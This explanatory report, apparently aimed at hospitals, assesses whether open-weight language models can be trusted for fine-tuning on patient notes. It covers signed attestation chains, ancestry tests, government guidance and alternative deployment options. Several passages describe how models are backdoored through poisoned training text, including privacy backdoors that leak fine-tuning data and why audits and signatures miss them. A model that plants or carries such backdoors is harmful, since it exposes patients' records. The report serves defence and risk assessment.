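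*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed statements that runs from the training data to each answer the finished model gives. Sharif, who works at the company CyberSecAI, submitted it in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual's draft, not an IETF standard, and was due to expire on October 2, 2026.

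The publisher first hashes every training document and combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the *root*, is left. This structure is called a *Merkle tree*. With four documents whose hashes are $h_1$ to $h_4$, the root is, in simplified form,

$$r = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\; H(h_3, h_4)\big)$$

To prove that the third document was in the data, the publisher reveals $h_4$ and $H(h_1, h_2)$, and anyone can recompute $r$ and compare. The proof stays short for very large collections. In Sharif's example, about 24 hashes are enough for 15 million documents.

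The publisher signs the root, then signs a second statement that contains the hash of the weights and the hash of the first statement. Further statements cover compressed copies of the model, the server it runs on and its individual answers.

These signatures make the publisher's account hard to change later, but they don't prove it is true. The second statement lists the weights alongside the data, but no calculation shows that the weights came from that data. A publisher could therefore train on the listed documents, run 1,000 tampering steps, sign the result, and still pass every check. The draft also includes a field for poison screening, which reports zero suspicious documents in the example, but this too relies on the publisher's word. A Merkle proof can show that a document was in the data, but not that the data contained nothing harmful, which is what the hospital wants to know.

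The record for compressed copies may be more useful in the short term. It lists the rounding error in each layer, so a hospital can reject a copy if any error is unusually large. Sharif cites research in which tampering with compressed models succeeded 88.7% of the time and passed standard security checks.

**Attested hardware.** Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying that program, using a key built in by the manufacturer. If a publisher trained a model this way, and the program hashed its input data and final weights, the chip's signature would link the weights to the data, which a signed record alone does not do. Sharif's draft calls for such a statement only when the model goes onto a server, not during training. The hospital would also have to trust the chip maker. If the chips were Nvidia's, it would be trusting a company that also signs its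 own models and is taking over the largest model hub.

**Ancestry tests.** Two models trained separately from random starting weights end up with almost unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned model usually stays close to its parent. An inspector who has both files can therefore often tell whether one came from the other. These tests are useful because models change names. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research on how a country-of-origin label can hide the earlier models that a product depends on. Finding the ancestor also tells the hospital which clean copy to use for comparing or merging weights. But a model with a clean ancestor can still contain a backdoor that someone added later.

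### Why a complete training record isn't enough

If a publisher releases all its data and code, and an independent group successfully repeats the training, the hospital knows how the model was made, but the data may still be harmful. Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that attackers can put malicious text on web pages that AI companies later collect for training. An honest publisher could list those pages in its data without realizing they are malicious.

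Planting a backdoor may take very little text. War on the Rocks cites research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in which 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. In a collection of 15 million documents, that is one in 60,000. A reviewer who read 10,000 random documents from that collection would have about a 15% chance of finding a poisoned one, and would still have to recognize it.

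That research concerned behavior backdoors, and nobody appears to have planted a privacy backdoor through public web pages. Zhang and colleagues used thousands of specially written examples, and someone reading the data would have a fair chance of noticing them. Wen and colleagues' attack on language models trains the model on the targeted records themselves, so a hospital could search a published dataset for its own patients' records.

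The accelerated model of Liu and colleagues is the main difficulty, because its basic version needs only extra training on ordinary text like the victim's. The training record would look exactly like that of an honest medical model, so an audit of it cannot distinguish the two. The hospital has to measure how much the model leaks after fine-tuning, or limit the leak with DP-SGD.

### What governments advise

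The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has moved toward judging AI models by how much anyone can find out about them. In May 2025, it issued joint advice with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners on protecting the data used to train and run AI, announced in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). In July 2026, it published a guide to open-source software for federal agencies that also covers AI models. CyberScoop reports that CISA warns agencies that an open-source license doesn't require an AI publisher to disclose enough for anyone to judge whether the model is trustworthy.

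CISA advises agencies to find out whether they can see a model's training data and training process, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). If they can't, they should treat the model as proprietary software whose origin is only partly known and manage the risk more strictly. The rule doesn't mention nationality. It covers most popular *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download but whose training data stays private, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models.

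The more detailed Australian guidance recommends keeping a register of approved model versions, testing each new version, and asking suppliers for an *AI bill of materials*, a list of a model's components and training data sources. It warns that checksums and signatures can't reveal changes made before publication.

However, the guidance doesn't cover privacy backdoors, in which a poisoned model leaks the data it is later trained on. It treats model poisoning and training data exposure as separate risks. It also groups differential privacy with anonymization as ways to obscure data, and says these don't prevent extraction. That is fair for anonymization but understates the protection from DP-SGD, which puts a proven limit on what an attacker can extract.

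Advice about models from rival states is harder to follow, because some of these models are among the best available. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A month later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in the hacking tests described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

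The House Homeland Security Committee concedes that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the 12 recommendations in the committees' report, including a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials, systematic evaluation, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These are proposals to lawmakers and agencies and do not bind hospitals today.

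An article in Just Security calls for better evidence on Chinese models and opposes both banning them and ignoring their risks. It counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability, hacking skills, resistance to hijacking and willingness to help with dangerous requests. The Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports security weaknesses and censorship. None of these reports describes a test of how much a model leaks after fine-tuning, which is the hospital's question.

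CAISI could add such a test fairly easily, since it already downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers. It could fine-tune each model on invented records and publish the detection rate. To be useful, the test would have to include American and European models too. It would give hospitals a baseline for honest models, which they currently lack, and hold every publisher to the same standard. A model whose backdoor has a secret trigger could still pass.

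Until someone runs such tests, a ban based on the publisher's nationality is an imprecise defense against this threat. It lowers the risk from one government but does nothing about a rogue employee in California, and it fails if an approved product is derived from a banned model. A hospital can reasonably consider the publisher's government, especially if that government would want its records. It should also ask who else could have changed the weights and whether anyone independent has checked them.

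### Alternatives to a downloaded base model

A hospital that doesn't want to rely on an unknown publisher's weights can train its own model, choose a smaller model with public training data and code, or pay a provider to fine-tune one of the provider's models, but each option still requires trusting someone.

| Option | Whom the hospital has to trust with its notes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
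| Downloaded open-weight model, ordinary fine-tuning | The publisher, its staff and its government | A backdoor might go unnoticed |
| The same model, with DP-SGD | The training software and whoever maintains it | Lower quality |
| Smaller, fully open model | Whoever has checked the public data and training | Lower quality, and perhaps nobody has checked |
| Model trained in-house from scratch | Its own staff, and the sources of its text and software | Cost, and a much weaker model |
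| Provider's hosted fine-tuning service | The provider, its staff, its contractors and its government | The notes leave the building |

A hospital that trains a model from scratch doesn't have to trust a publisher. It might manage this for a narrow task such as sorting notes by department, but a model that writes good summaries needs far more text and computing power than most hospitals have. If the hospital collected the extra text from the web, some of the pages might be poisoned.

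Fully open models are the more realistic choice for an organization that wants evidence. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, has released its OLMo language models with their training data, code and checkpoints. This openness protects users only if someone has checked the release, so the hospital should look for a model for which someone independent has repeated at least part of the training. A smaller model has another advantage, since larger ones mostly leaked more in Wen and colleagues' tests. The hospital can test whether a smaller model summarizes notes well enough on public notes before using any of its own.

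A hosted service is the most convenient option and requires the most trust. The provider receives the notes themselves, so a dishonest provider wouldn't need a backdoor to get them. The hospital depends on the provider's contract, security and staff, and on the laws of every country where the provider stores data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organizations to confirm which suppliers can access their data, how those suppliers use it, and whether it will leave the country.

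Contracts and audits give a hospital some legal hold over a provider, which it doesn't have over an anonymous uploader. But if the same company offers both a hosted service and downloadable weights, the download exposes the hospital to less risk. The company has the notes from the first day if the hospital uses the hosted service, but after a download it gets them only if it planted a backdoor and can also reach the fine-tuned model.
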